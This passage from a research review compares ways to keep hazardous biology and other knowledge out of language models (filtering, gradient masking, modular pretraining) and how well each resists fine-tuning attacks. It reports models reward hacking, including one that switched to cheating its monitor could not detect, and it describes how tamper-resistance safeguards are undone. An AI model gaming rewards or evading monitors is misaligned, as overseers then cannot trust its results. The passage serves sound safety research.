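The collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The masked and filtered models needed more than 60% of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than 10%. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the model's knowledge of biology, and that the other models had to learn much of the subject for the first time.

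Filtering did about as well as masking, as the difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is too small to matter much. The durability therefore seems to come from the ordinary weights never having learned the material, rather than from anything specific to masking.

The masked model was also slightly worse at other subjects, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started equally good at general subjects. The masked model still took about as long as the weakly filtered one to relearn biology, but it improved faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of its knowledge only superficially.

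These figures are for one small model and one target. A model that predicts encyclopedia articles about biology as well as a 254-million-parameter model does is still far from having a dangerous capability. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for useful tests of such capabilities.

### Why masking tolerates mislabelled text

Masking has an advantage over filtering when some labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, all the weights can learn from it. Under masking, a missed article usually ends up in the unlabelled text, where the reserved weights may learn most of its content, an effect researchers call absorption.

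It can happen because the slope for a neuron's outgoing weight depends on how active the neuron is. Suppose a reserved neuron that has learned to respond to biology has an activity of 2 on an unlabelled biology article, while an ordinary neuron has an activity of 0.5. If both feed the same output, the slope for the reserved neuron's outgoing weight is four times as large, so training changes that weight four times as much. Each unit of that change also affects the output four times as much, because the program multiplies the weight by the neuron's activity. The reserved neuron therefore accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the change in the output, and deleting it removes that share.

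Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. The model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text if they had instead used a filter that missed it.

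The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

The Wikipedia experiment is a more realistic test, because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The masked model learned less biology than even the strictly filtered one, but more medicine, chemistry and environmental science. On those related subjects, an ordinary model could have matched the masked model with 38% less computing, compared with 67% less for the strictly filtered model and 7% less for the weakly filtered one.

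Masking also made training on general subjects about 5% less efficient. The filtered models did slightly better than the ordinary one on these subjects because they trained on other text in place of the removed biology text.

### Filtering a much larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the final stage, they also tried a filter that sent flagged documents to a second classifier and removed about half as many. Neither version noticeably harmed the models' unrelated abilities.

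The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The test lasted only about 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show what longer training would do.

The difference was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning can easily expose knowledge that a model already has, but a model without knowledge of biological threats learns little about them from Wikipedia text.

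O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps takes little compute in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the biology collection they used belongs to a set of tests and data that cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous data might be harder to obtain, but nobody knows how closely the effort of collecting data relates to how well it restores the missing knowledge.

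Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of the knowledge it lacks, without any fine-tuning.

The measurements are limited because they rely on factual questions about biology, not on tasks that a person planning an attack would have to carry out. Always choosing the longest answer also scores 46% on the original four-option multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version that doesn't show the options.

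Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that one set of the resulting models wasn't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering can't replace training a model to refuse.

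Filtering out individual tokens can remove a subject more thoroughly than filtering out whole documents, because a document about something else may contain a sentence about medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this by removing medical tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole documents reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

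Both filters had a larger effect on larger models. Token filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

### Larger models with removable parts

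The AI company Anthropic points out that filtering produces a model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both versions in a single training run, using models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

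They added a small module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on one of these subjects always trained its own module but changed the shared weights only some of the time. The developer could then switch each module on or off. As with the modular networks discussed earlier, separate modules don't guarantee separate knowledge, so the separation depends mostly on the rules about which weights may change.

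With complete labels, switching off a module worked nearly as well as filtering. A simpler method also worked nearly as well. It trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each subject through a removable LoRA adapter. All three methods keep most or all of the sensitive knowledge out of the shared weights, which fits the explanation the Wikipedia experiment suggested.

Masking again worked better than filtering and LoRA when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. After they switched off the modules, the masked model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered and LoRA models matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Part of an ordinary model's progress on virology text comes from learning English and general science, so 60% doesn't necessarily mean poor removal.

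Roland and colleagues also report that larger models recovered less of the removed knowledge after retraining. This is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because they retrained every model on only about 500,000 tokens per subject. That was roughly 20% of the text on a subject that the smallest model had originally trained on, but only about 0.2% for the largest model, which had trained on far more text. They also trained the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters only once each.

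The comparison with an ordinary model of the same size can also mislead. In a separate summary, Roland and colleagues explain that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they had fallen further behind their ordinary counterparts. They also say that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

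In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made much smaller pieces of knowledge removable. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article received a random set of 100. Any two articles therefore shared only 1.25 neurons from the pool on average. A fact found in one article tends to be stored in that article's neurons, because training on other articles rarely changes them.

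Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article but preserved facts that appeared in several articles. In a separate experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books from a model in the same way. The removal resisted a relearning test that took fewer than 10 steps to reverse unlearning applied after training.

The largest experiments target behaviour instead of knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They added two adapters to an existing model and used a monitor to flag cheating. Flagged answers could change only one adapter, which the researchers deleted after training.

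In an arithmetic puzzle, the monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. When Ward, Hu and colleagues penalised flagged answers, an 8-billion-parameter model switched to another method and cheated about 26% of the time. Routing flagged answers to the removable adapter reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. When they trained the same two adapters without routing, the model cheated about 22% of the time.

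They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating, and tested it on 99 new tasks. When prompted to cheat, the model never did so after the deletion, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without that prompt, the benefit was less clear, because most of the methods they compared led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of the tasks. The experiment used one training run per method.

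These results show that routing can work in larger models, but Ward and colleagues measured the behaviour just after deletion, not after more training. They also found only weak evidence of absorption. In small exploratory runs, gradient sizes didn't separate the two adapters as clearly as they separated reserved and ordinary weights in Shilov and colleagues' work.

### Making a model hard to fine-tune

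Some developers have tried to make safeguards resist tampering by training a finished model against simulated attempts to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could consistently undo existing methods of tamper resistance within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes far fewer. Outside evaluators found that one prominent method, TAR, resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. A method's designers can therefore greatly overestimate how much fine-tuning is needed to remove its safeguards.

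Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, tried to make a model resist fine-tuning on any subject by pretraining it under a hidden mask. After about 500 warm-up steps, they chose the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and trained only those for the rest of pretraining. The network still used the other 30%, which stayed at their starting values. The developer would then release all the weights but keep secret which ones had been trained.

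Ordinary fine-tuning of the released model changes both groups of weights. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this disrupts the model, because the loss should rise steeply when the untrained weights move. But their proof doesn't show whether the loss initially slopes up or down as those weights move, and for small enough steps the slope matters more than the curvature. Freeing weights can also improve a model, as it did when Han and colleagues lifted the masks on pruned image classifiers, although those weights started at zero.

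The experiments show that the mask makes fine-tuning less effective without preventing it. Here are the results for a model with about 1.1 billion parameters when all its weights were free to change:

| Task | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Hidden mask, before | Hidden mask, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 50.7% | 83.1% | 50.8% | 76.0% |
| Matching questions with the same meaning | 36.8% | 86.5% | 38.7% | 78.2% |
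| Checking whether a sentence answers a question | 50.6% | 79.4% | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| Checking whether one text implies another | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 46.6% |

On film reviews, the masked model still gained 25 percentage points, compared with 32 for the ordinary one. A person trying to add a harmful capability might accept the smaller gain, though none of the tests involved such capabilities.

The claim that the mask preserves a model's original abilities is also hard to judge, because the models had few abilities to lose. Guessing would score about 50% on three of the four tasks. Pretraining covered only about 164 million tokens, around 1% of what Roland and colleagues used for a smaller model.

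The protection depends on keeping the mask secret. Wang and colleagues also assume that an outsider doesn't know what share of the weights was trained or what pattern of slopes the mask produces. They argue that the slopes of the two groups overlap too much to reveal the mask, but they didn't test this against people trying to find it. If the mask leaked, the developer couldn't recall copies of the model already downloaded.

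This protection also worsens the results of ordinary fine-tuning for legitimate users, such as a hospital adapting a model to its records, because the method can't distinguish them from people with harmful aims. The hospital could ask the developer for the mask and train only the permitted weights, which generally worked better than training without the mask. But Wang and colleagues describe this as only a partial remedy, and every authorised user who receives the mask could leak it.
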